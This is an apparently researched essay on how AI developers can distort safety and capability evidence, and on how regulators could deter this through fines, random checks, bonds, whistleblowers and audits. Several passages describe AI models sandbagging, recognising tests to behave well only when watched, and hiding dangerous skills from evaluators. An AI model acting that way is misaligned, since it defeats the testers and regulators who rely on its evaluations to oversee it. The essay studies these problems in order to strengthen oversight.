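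When a benchmark's answers have leaked, a developer that does nothing gets an inflated score, while one that wants an accurate score has to pay to find and remove the affected questions. Some developers make the effort. Anthropic screened its Opus 4.7 results for signs of memorisation and left the flagged questions out of its headline figures, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified altogether.

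A developer can also train for a test deliberately. Using a fixed training budget, Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This gain required only access to the data, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data.

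OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on them. These accounts contain no evidence that it broke the agreement, but the main deterrent would have been the risk of someone finding out.

### How far apart can honest scores be?

A score can be inflated or deflated without anyone having faked it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5. On one mathematics test, the scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and organisations outside OpenAI published both the lowest and the highest. For 95% of the results, the publisher left out at least one of two basic settings needed to repeat the test.

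Faults in a test can also push scores down. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed 138 coding tasks that its o3 model had failed and attributed 59.4% of the failures to the test. Another team had found that the question or its comments contained the solution in about a third of the successes on an earlier version of the test.

Honest testers' scores can differ by 14 points, so a developer can choose a favourable number without faking anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research showing that developers often use non-standard prompts and that outside tests often give substantially lower scores than developers report. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), most scores for frontier models come from their developers, and independent checks arrive weeks to months after a release. The model is already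 earning money by then.

However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant sign that models appear more capable on tests whose results developers publish than on other tests. Heavy optimisation for the published tests, or selective reporting of them, should produce such a gap. The study used a loose definition, counting a test as optimised-for if any leading developer had ever reported a result on it, and the lack of significance doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that large distortions are less common than you would expect given how easy they are to produce. This may be because developers worry about their reputations, or because customers notice when a model falls short of its scores.

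Keeping test questions secret makes the answers harder to memorise. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI developers, customers and evaluators. On most tests, switching from public to private versions brought scores closer to what customers experienced, but on a few it widened the gap. These simulated results are hypotheses rather than forecasts.

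### What does a point cost?

The simplest way to raise a score is to keep repeating the test, so the price of a run gives a rough price for faking. *GardenBench* (2026) collects recent figures. In one exercise, running nine models on nine tests cost $40,000, or about $500 per pairing. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a demanding reasoning test, cost $26,000 at its most efficient setting.

Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 95% of 1,000 dangerous requests, with new requests drawn for each run, and lets the developer submit its best result. The table shows the average cost to a developer of retesting an unsafe model until it passes by luck.

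| True refusal rate | Chance of passing one run | Average number of runs needed | Cost at $500 a run | Cost at $26,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 10% | 10 | $5,000 | $260,000 |
| 93% | 0.6% | 170 | $85,000 | $4.4 million |
| 92% | 0.013% | 7,700 | $3.9 million | $200 million |

Faking the first missing point costs very little, while faking the third costs a lot. When costs rise this steeply, a faking-proof rule can do little, because it depends on the cost of faking the first point.

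The revenue from a frontier release is harder to determine. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A company at that threshold would earn back the $260,000 in under five hours if its revenue depended on the launch. The amount at stake is also growing quickly. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

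In the earlier example of a $1 billion approval and a 95% standard, the ideal outcome required faking to cost at least $200 million a point. At $26,000 a run, the first point in the table costs less than 1/700 of that. A developer with methods better than luck would pay even less for later points.

A regulator could stop this trick by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring the developer to report them all. To cheat this way, the developer would then have to hide the extra runs, and the cost of faking would depend on the chance of being caught and the consequences.

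### Why a low score is easier to fake than a high one

A developer can raise a capability score only so far. If the questions are new and someone else watches the test, the developer can't make its model solve problems that are beyond it. Lowering a score has no such limit, because a model can fail a test for many reasons besides lacking the skill.

A model's score depends on how much work the testers put into finding out what it can do. In the earlier hacking example, the same model scored 20% with one attempt per task and 89% with ten. A tester who stops at one attempt gets the lower score and saves money. The cost of faking can therefore be below zero when the developer hopes not to find a dangerous skill. Nobody has to lie, because the testers may sincerely believe they tried hard enough.

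A low score from the developer's own testing is then little better as evidence than the developer's word that the model is safe. Approval rules that required an even lower score wouldn't fix this, because if every developer can reach the bottom of the scale without effort, a model at the bottom is no more likely to be safe than any other.

A detailed account of the testing would help readers judge the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological risks against a reporting checklist. Many reports gave some basic information about how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, but readers may need more detail to tell whether the results come close to the model's full abilities. The study also suggests that developers announce in advance which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk,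 so that they can't reinterpret an unwelcome score later.

The model itself can also produce misleading scores. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that an AI model could similarly behave well during a test and differently in use, or perform below its ability on a test. A developer might cause this deliberately, or it could arise unintentionally from training.

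They use a simple calculation to show how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding model is unsafe, and an unsafe model would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the model writes no insecure code in 1,000 tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But that assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If an unsafe model could always recognise a test and behave well in it, the chance would stay at 50% however many tests of this kind the model passed.

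Outsiders can look for signs of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined GPT-5 before its release. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, so the check on the score relied partly on the developer's own statements.

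### Asking for a high score instead

A regulator can avoid part of the problem by choosing tests on which a high score is the good result, because a developer that makes little effort on them does badly. Such tests could measure what share of planted misuse attempts a developer's monitoring system catches, or how long the company's computers withstand a professional attempt to steal the model. MLCommons, an industry body, measures how well models keep refusing harmful requests when people try to get round their safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) warns that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", so such scores should be read alongside capability scores.

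A high score is harder to fake when it measures ability than when it measures good behaviour. To catch 99% of attempts it has never seen, a monitoring system has to be able to recognise them, whereas a model may refuse 99% of the harmful requests in a test only because it recognised the test. The regulator should therefore prefer evidence about the safeguards around a model, as long as the developer uses the same safeguards after launch.

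Claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill fit this approach less easily. One possibility is to require a high score from the testers. An outside body could prepare a model with a known hidden skill and ask the developer's team to find it. If the team failed, the low scores it reports for other models would be weak evidence that they lack dangerous skills. Success would show that the team can find a hidden skill, although it might still look less hard at its own company's model.

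The regulator could also compare a low score with the high ones that the developer advertises. A model that is excellent at ordinary programming but appears very bad at hacking should be investigated further. However, this method catches only large discrepancies. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* compared 34 models on a coding test and a test of graduate-level science questions. Based on its figures, a model that solves 60% of the coding tasks should score about 77% on the science questions, give or take 16 points. A developer could therefore lower one score by ten points without the result looking unusual.

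### How accurate have developers' own reports been?

Besides test scores, developers publish risk reports, which interpret the scores, and safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do in response. Outsiders have recently compared the reports and frameworks with other evidence.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The factor of two matters because the company's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Anthropic reaches that threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

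METR read the private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

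The public report therefore understated how fast Anthropic's research might be accelerating, without giving a clearly false number. To do this, Anthropic only had to leave out its doubts. The estimate was also very close to the company's own threshold, where small changes in wording matter most. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

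METR could make this comparison only because Anthropic gave it access, so readers can't repeat it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so the public can rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, but METR was still working mostly with what Anthropic had shown it. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that METR's practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

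Anthropic's August report also contained bad news that the company could have kept quiet. Since May 2025, Anthropic had released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with its contractors over eleven months, until April 2026. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A company that invented its reports to suit itself would be unlikely to include either statement. But the filter failure also shows that a developer can be wrong about its own safeguards for most of a year, and the public learned about it four months after it was fixed.

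### Moving the bar instead of the score

A developer that sets its own standard can also change it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, traced 710 commitments from one version to the next, and compared the changes with the developers' own accounts of them.

About 64% of the material changes were silent under a strict standard, meaning that someone reading only the developer's account would not learn what had changed and in which direction. Under a looser standard, which only requires the account to mention the general subject, 30% were silent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers were silent about 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

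These figures depend on many judgements about what counts as a material change. Zhu designed the rules for these judgements, and AI models did the first round of coding and the repeat checks. No second person coded independently. The figures also depend heavily on the definition used, as the gap between 64% and 30% shows. Anthropic does better than the overall figures suggest, because it has published marked-up copies showing every change since version 2.2 of its policy. California requires a developer to publish a justification for any material change to its framework, but not a list of the changes.

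Many commitments are also too vague for anyone to show that a developer has broken them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many reserved the right to act "as appropriate". A penalty for false statements adds little to the cost of faking if the developer has said nothing definite enough to be false.

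### Does AI make convincing evidence cheap?

Regulators read documents as well as scores. A thorough safety case once took skilled people months to write, so having one was some evidence of care. AI can now produce a polished document much faster, whether or not careful work lies behind it. Science and hiring ran into this problem first. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) mentions a study of research manuscripts in which more sophisticated writing was associated with more success at publication for human authors, but less success for papers written with AI's help.

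In Achim's model, an editor decides how closely to review each paper based on how ambitious it looks. Ambitious papers used to be hard for weak researchers to imitate. When AI makes them easier to write, the editor has to demand more to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and reviewers have to check the extra material. Eventually this takes more time than the reviewers have, so the editor stops trying to separate some of the strong researchers from the weak ones, and more review time goes to weak papers. Reviewers who care about finding good work then offer less time. Beyond a certain point, making research easier to produce can reduce the amount of knowledge that anyone verifies, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

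The same could happen to an AI regulator that responded to a flood of impressive safety cases by asking for longer ones. In Achim's model, the problem disappears if the editor can observe quality directly, and better tools for checking quality reduce it. A regulator would therefore do better to spend its money on testing models than on reviewing longer safety cases.

It could also use AI to do the reading. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) examines a journal whose experts can review only some of its papers, so an automated tool screens the rest. Authors can run the same tool and pay to remove whatever it objects to, without making the research any better. Suppose experts read a quarter of the papers and the fixes cost 3. The fixes help only if the paper goes to the tool, which happens 75% of the time, so an author will pay for them if acceptance is worth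 at least 4. When some authors do this and others don't, the value of acceptance settles at 4, apart from any fee. That value then depends on the price of getting past the tool, and no longer on how well the tool detects bad papers.

A frontier launch is worth far more than the cost of a few repairs to a document, so every developer would make them. An automated check that developers could run in advance would soon pass nearly everything. Fourie's model assumes that expert reviewers never make mistakes and that authors can't game them, which overrates the experts. But the model supports keeping part of the review unpredictable and outside applicants' control.

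AI may also change which developers are good at producing evidence. If it made faking easier by the same amount for everybody, a regulator could allow for that. In Qian and Yu's model of hiring, the greater danger is that applicants come to differ more in their skill at producing reports. As they do, an employer that counts the applicants' costs does best to rely almost entirely on qualifications it can see for itself. It hires the people with the strongest qualifications directly and uses reports only to give some of the others a second chance.

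This would be risky advice for an AI regulator if "qualifications" meant a company's reputation, because a respected developer can still build a dangerous model. It makes more sense if the regulator relies on facts it has observed itself, such as its own test results. Reports could then help it decide which borderline models deserve more testing.

AI also makes some checks easier, as METR's automated review of GPT-5's reasoning showed. And it should weaken evidence from the physical world less than it weakens documents. AI can write a report of a volunteer trial that never took place, but an inspector can ask to meet the volunteers. However, when AI is used both to produce evidence and to check it, the developer of a new frontier model starts with an advantage because it can use the model before the regulator can.

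## Who can make a false report expensive, and how much checking does that take?

For a few thousand dollars, a developer can rerun a test until its model passes, and it saves money by searching half-heartedly for dangerous skills. For faking to cost nearly as much as approval is worth, other people have to impose most of the cost. Customers could leave, investors could sue, or a government could fine the developer. Customers and investors look especially useful because they already have reasons to pay attention.

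### Customers who want to hear the opposite

A developer that wants a regulator to think its model is weak usually wants customers to think it is strong. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that this kind of conflict can make a statement believable even when lying carries no penalty, provided both audiences hear the same statement.

Suppose a regulator restricts models it believes to be highly capable, and the restrictions cost any developer 5. Customers pay more for a model they believe to be highly capable. The extra revenue is worth 8 to the developer if the model is highly capable, but only 3 if it isn't, because disappointed customers soon cancel.

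If developers spoke only to the regulator, they would all say their models were weak, and if they spoke only to customers, they would all say their models were strong, so neither audience would learn anything. When a developer speaks publicly to both, saying its model is strong attracts customers but also brings restrictions that cost 5. A developer with a strong model gains 3 by saying so (8 − 5), while one with a weak model would lose 2 (3 − 5). Both therefore tell the truth, although nobody checks and lying carries no penalty in itself. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". It depends on the restrictions costing between 3 and 8. If they cost 9, every developer would claim to have a weak model, and if they cost 2, every developer would claim to have a strong one.

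A second audience, such as customers, can help even when its presence alone doesn't make free statements believable. If a low capability score wins approval worth $1 billion but loses $700 million in sales, the developer gains only $300 million by faking the score, so a much smaller cost is enough to deter faking.

Economists say that someone with reasons to lie in both directions has *countervailing incentives*. Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, in *On Countervailing Incentives* (1995), studied contracts with an agent whose outside opportunities depend on its private information. Such an agent may want to seem worse to get easier terms, but also better to suggest that it has good alternatives. They found that the best contract depends on how the outside opportunities vary with the private information.

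A regulator could try to create incentives of this kind. Suppose each point a developer reports on a hacking-skill score costs it $3 million in extra safeguards, but also brings it government cyber-defence work worth $2 million. The developer then gains only $1 million by understating its score by a point. If the government work were worth $4 million a point, developers would overstate their scores instead, so the regulator would have to know both amounts fairly well.

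These arguments fail if a developer can tell regulators one thing and customers another. It can publish a modest score and show large customers the model's full abilities in a private demonstration. Even without a demonstration, customers can try the model once it is on sale, and then they have little reason to care what the developer told the regulator. Many customers also have no interest in the skills that worry regulators most, so a bank buying a programming assistant, for example, won't pay less because the model is bad at designing viruses.

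Customers and regulators mostly want the same thing from safety scores, so a second audience only increases the reward for faking them. Customers give developers some reason to make models safer, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a company supplying a model to other businesses may invest too little in safety, because the fees it collects don't reflect the full benefit. That result covers everyday errors such as bad legal advice. Customers have even less reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

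### Warnings that rivals can hear

A second audience can also stop a developer from reporting honestly. A developer might tell a government privately about a dangerous flaw so that others can prepare for it, but say nothing if customers or competitors would also hear. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion".

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory with hard evidence that its model has a dangerous skill. A public warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, because dangerous skills are more common in advanced models. The rival may then speed up its own research, which hurts an advanced laboratory more because it has a bigger lead to lose.

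Suppose 60% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it sees at least a 50% chance that it faces an advanced one. A laboratory gains 4 from warning, minus a reporting cost that varies evenly from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2. In Ding's model, the rival then speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories warn 20% of the time and the others 30%. Both would warn 40% of the time if rivals never reacted. The rival can't profitably speed up after every warning, because advanced laboratories would then stay silent and only less advanced ones would warn.

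If a government raises the value of warning from 4 to 5, both kinds of laboratory warn a quarter more often, but the rival speeds up after 62.5% of warnings instead of 50%. An official who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, all accurate, and might miss that the rival was speeding up more often. Ding shows that voluntary warnings lower the risk of a shared accident when preventing one is a laboratory's only reason to warn. Subsidies can undo this reduction in risk. A confidential channel for warnings reduces the rival's reaction to public ones.

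A regulator may therefore want to make general claims about capability public, so that customers hear them too, but accept reports of specific dangers in private.

### A safety statement in a share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks to investors, who can sue if the description is false. Anthropic filed a prospectus this autumn while it was still assessing whether it had reached the threshold in its safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, the company said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the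 company observes a doubling or expects one.

Securities law can make a false statement expensive even if no official has checked it. The cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". But under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to people who buy its shares in an offering if the prospectus contains a material misstatement, even one made in good faith. Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of that range. If a misstatement cost the buyers 1% of that, they could claim about $610 million, compared with California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

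In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In a revised version a week later, it added that this had already occurred. American court rulings may explain the change, since they have found that companies can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

This case has limits as evidence. Warnings help protect a company against lawsuits, so companies tend to warn about almost everything, and a warning that every company would give is little better as evidence than a statement a company risks nothing by making. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) notes that the prospectus mentions "existential risk to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) still thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, and says it mentions existential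 risk only briefly.

The statement about the threshold is more specific, but it wasn't clearly against the company's interest. Mowshowitz describes using AI to speed up AI research as Anthropic's core business plan. If investors see it that way too, meeting the threshold is good news for them, even though it would worry regulators. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so the forecast would be hard to prove false.

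Anthropic also didn't tell every audience the same thing at the same time. The day before the amendment, it wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's expected progress. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only those would have missed the news. METR had also published findings on the acceleration five days earlier, and these may have influenced Anthropic as much as the law did.

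Investor law also has a narrower purpose than safety law. It punishes a false statement because investors lost money. Shareholders have no claim over a false statement about a public danger if the danger never affects the share price.

### How large does a fine have to be?

A regulator can make faking expensive more directly by fining developers that do it. Suppose a developer with an unsafe model would gain V from a false approval. With probability p, someone detects the false report in time to stop the launch, and the developer then gains nothing and pays a fine of F. The developer expects to gain (1 − p)V and to pay pF. It has no reason to lie if

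p ≥ V/(V + F).

If the regulator discovers the false report only after the developer has profited from the approval, the developer keeps V and the condition becomes p ≥ V/F. The table shows what each condition requires when approval is worth $1 billion.

| Fine | Chance of detection needed, if in time to stop the launch | Chance of detection needed, if the developer keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
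| $1 million | 99.9% | No chance is high enough |
| $1 billion | 50% | 100% |
| $9 billion | 10% | 11% |

With a fine of $1 million, almost all the deterrence comes from the chance of losing the approval, so the regulator has to check nearly every report. A fine of $9 billion would let it check far fewer. But penalties of any size can't replace verification, because they deter no one unless there is some chance that someone will discover the true score.

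A developer also can't pay a fine larger than its assets. If a developer has $200 million in assets and approval is worth $1 billion to it, the chance of detection has to be at least 83% to deter a false report, however large the legal fine is.

Large developers can pay much larger fines, but they also have more to gain. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale. If a launch were worth a tenth of a year's revenue at that rate, or $6.8 billion, the company could pay a fine nine times as large. If it were worth half a year's revenue, or $34 billion, a fine nine times as large would be more than twice the company's cash. Even a fine that took all $131 billion would then require a 21% chance of detection to deter a false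 report. Much of that cash is also already committed, since Rijo reports commitments of $895.4 billion for computing power.

### Bonds, insurance and insiders

A regulator could ask a developer to deposit the fine in advance. The regulator would return the money if no false statement came to light within, say, three years. Such a bond lets the regulator collect the fine even if the company has since spent its other money or gone bankrupt. It differs from an entry fee because an honest developer gets it back.

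Posting a bond costs even honest developers money. A developer that borrows $1 billion at 8% and earns 4% on the deposit loses $120 million over three years. A small company might not be able to borrow that much. The regulator also needs a fair way to decide who forfeits a bond, since developers would fight hard over sums this large.

Insurance could weaken the deterrent because somebody else pays. If a policy covered all a developer's losses from an unsafe launch at a fixed price, the developer would have less reason to find out whether the model was safe. Insurance helps when the insurer inspects the developer and charges more for worse models, but then the insurer does the verification. Many insurers are reluctant to take on the risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their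 policies, and to require explicit coverage when buying from frontier developers.

Insiders can raise the chance of detection at little cost to the regulator. If 20 employees know about a faked score and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, compared with 14% if only three know. Rules that involve more people in a test, or require several of them to sign the result, therefore make faking riskier. Rewards can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. A similar share would make up for a lost career in AI if the fine were $1 billion, but hardly if it were $1 million.

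Whistleblowers can report only what they know. As AI does more of the work inside a laboratory, fewer people may be able to notice a distorted test. In its prospectus, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes". Under its safety policy, the company plans to keep detailed records of critical development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. An outside inspector could use such records, provided nobody had altered them.

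### How few checks are enough?

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) ask how few reports a decision-maker has to check. Their main example is a home exam where students report their own scores. Students can lie freely, but the teacher can call some of them in to repeat the exam under supervision. In the basic version, the repeat always reveals the true score.

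If the teacher could impose any penalty, a tiny chance of a check would be enough to keep students honest. Meir and colleagues assume that the penalty can be at most F, measured on the same scale as the scores. They also require that honesty be best for each student whatever the others do, and that no honest student ever get less than the true score. The best rule then checks a reported score t with probability t/(t + F). This is the same formula as for fines, with the reported score in place of the value of approval.

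The more a developer stands to gain from a claim, the more often the regulator has to check it. Suppose a release to a quarter of the market is worth a quarter as much as full approval, and the largest fine equals the value of full approval. The regulator should then check 50% of the developers that seek full approval and 20% of those that seek the smaller release.

The regulator can reduce the number of checks by giving every developer a minimum. If every developer is entitled to a release worth 0.2 without a check, one with an unsafe model has less to gain by lying, and the regulator has to check only 40% of the claims to full approval. However, the worst models then get more than they deserve. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their requirements has a better trade-off between checks and generosity. Using real scores from the SAT, an American college admissions test, they find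 that a teacher whose only punishment for cheating is to take away the grade could check 20% of students and keep the average undeserved credit below 5% of the grade. If even one kind of student deserved zero, the teacher would have to check everyone to eliminate undeserved credit.

For AI, the minimum would be dangerous if it meant a small public release of every model, but could be reasonable if it meant a release to a few vetted laboratories.

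A regulator can also save effort by ignoring claims that wouldn't change its decision. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a case where several applicants want one prize and the decision-maker can pay to learn any applicant's true quality. There are no fines, so a liar loses only the prize. The best rule names a favoured applicant in advance, who wins without a check if no one else makes a strong enough claim. Otherwise the decision-maker checks the applicant with the highest claimed quality minus the cost of checking, and gives that applicant the prize if the claim is true.

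Suppose two developers compete for a government contract, their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a check costs 0.8. If the other developer claims a quality above 4, the official should check whichever developer claims more. Otherwise, the official should give the contract to the favoured developer without checking. Under this rule, the official checks 60% of the time and gains 6.08 on average, compared with 5.87 from always checking and 5 from never checking.

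AI developers don't compete for a single approval, so the favoured applicant has no obvious counterpart among them. But a regulator can still skip checking any developer that admits its model falls short. If a third of models meet the standard, the fine equals the value of approval and every developer reports honestly, the regulator has to check half of the models reported as meeting the standard, or about 17% of all models.

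There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could probably check every launch. If six companies each launched four major models a year, that would mean only 24 checks. Checking every score would probably be harder, because a developer may submit hundreds with each model, so random checks are useful. If the regulator repeats each test with a 10% chance, a developer that faked one score has a 10% chance of being caught, while a developer that faked seven has a 52% chance.

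### When the check can be wrong

A repeated test can also be wrong, which makes a large fine a problem for honest developers. Suppose a check catches 80% of false reports but also wrongly accuses 2% of honest developers. With a fine equal to the value of approval, the regulator has to check 62.5% of the developers that claim to meet the standard. With a fine nine times as large, it has to check only 12.5%. Honest developers lose 2.5% of the value of approval on average in both cases, because the rarer checks offset the larger fine. But a wrongly accused developer loses both the approval and the fine, which together come to twice the value of approval under the smaller fine and ten times that value under the larger one. A court is unlikely to uphold the larger fine if an honest mistake could have caused the discrepancy.

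Meir and colleagues offer a rule under which the regulator doesn't have to decide who lied and needs only a check that is right on average. The regulator checks a reported score r, between 0 and 1, with probability r. The applicant gets a reward of r + ¼ if it isn't checked and 2s − ¾ if it is, where s is its score in the check, so a very low s leads to a penalty. An applicant with a true score of 0.6 can expect a reward of 0.61 if it reports honestly and 0.52 if it claims 0.9.

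For any claim, the difference is the square of the exaggeration, as 0.09 is the square of 0.3 here. Random checks can therefore create the rising cost of lying in Kartik's simple model, even if the report itself costs nothing to fake. But if scores are spread evenly, the regulator checks half of the applicants under this rule, and an applicant with a true score of zero still gets a reward of ¼.

The choice of test matters too. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025), a decision-maker hears a claim and then chooses a test that false claims sometimes pass. Suppose safe models pass test A 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30%, while the rates for test B are 80% and 40%. A regulator that used test A and then failed one in nine of the passing models at random would still pass 80% of safe models, but only about 27% of unsafe ones, so it never has a reason to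 use test B. Ball and Kattwinkel show that when each claim has a best test in this sense, the decision-maker never needs to use any other test for that claim.

Often no single test is best for every purpose. One test may be good at catching models that would help a hacker but poor at catching models that would help a poisoner, while another has the opposite weakness. The right choice then depends on how the regulator plans to use the result.

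Ball and Kattwinkel also assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose. A decision-maker can reserve a reward for good pianists, for example, but not for bad ones, because good pianists would play badly to get it. Deliberate failure is a serious problem for claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Repeating the developer's test won't help if the model, or the people preparing it, can again do less than their best. The regulator has to make it harder for them to hold back, for example by letting outside testers retrain the model on the task.

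### What would an auditor have to see?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors use non-public information to verify frontier developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it.

The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline and the second, which involves more access and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Many of the contributors work for organisations that audit, test or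 insure AI, so they might gain from the proposal, but they acknowledge that today's audits can't catch a determined liar with the known probability that the penalty formula assumes.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) focuses on testing the models and describes three levels of access for testers. At the first, testers can only ask a model questions and read its answers. At the second, they also see some of its internal workings and substantial information about it. At the third, they have full access and can retrain it. More access helps testers find dangerous skills that a model doesn't show in ordinary use, which makes it harder to hide those skills by failing tests on purpose. More access also makes it easier to steal the model or learn how to get round its safeguards.

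Time is another constraint. The testing organisation Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that some evaluations last more than 20 working days, which gives testers time to design new tests and repeat surprising results.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review can vary. For an October review, METR worked only from the company's internal risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. For a November assessment of research acceleration, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development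 amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic could again redact, but METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. A commercial auditor would depend more on its clients. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies. They also think an audit's conclusions should lapse once the facts behind them change, since a new model version can make a report out of date within days.

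### Proving which model took the test

Some checks may eventually need less trust in the developer or the auditor. Cryptography could let a developer prove that a particular model gave certain answers to a test, without handing over the model.

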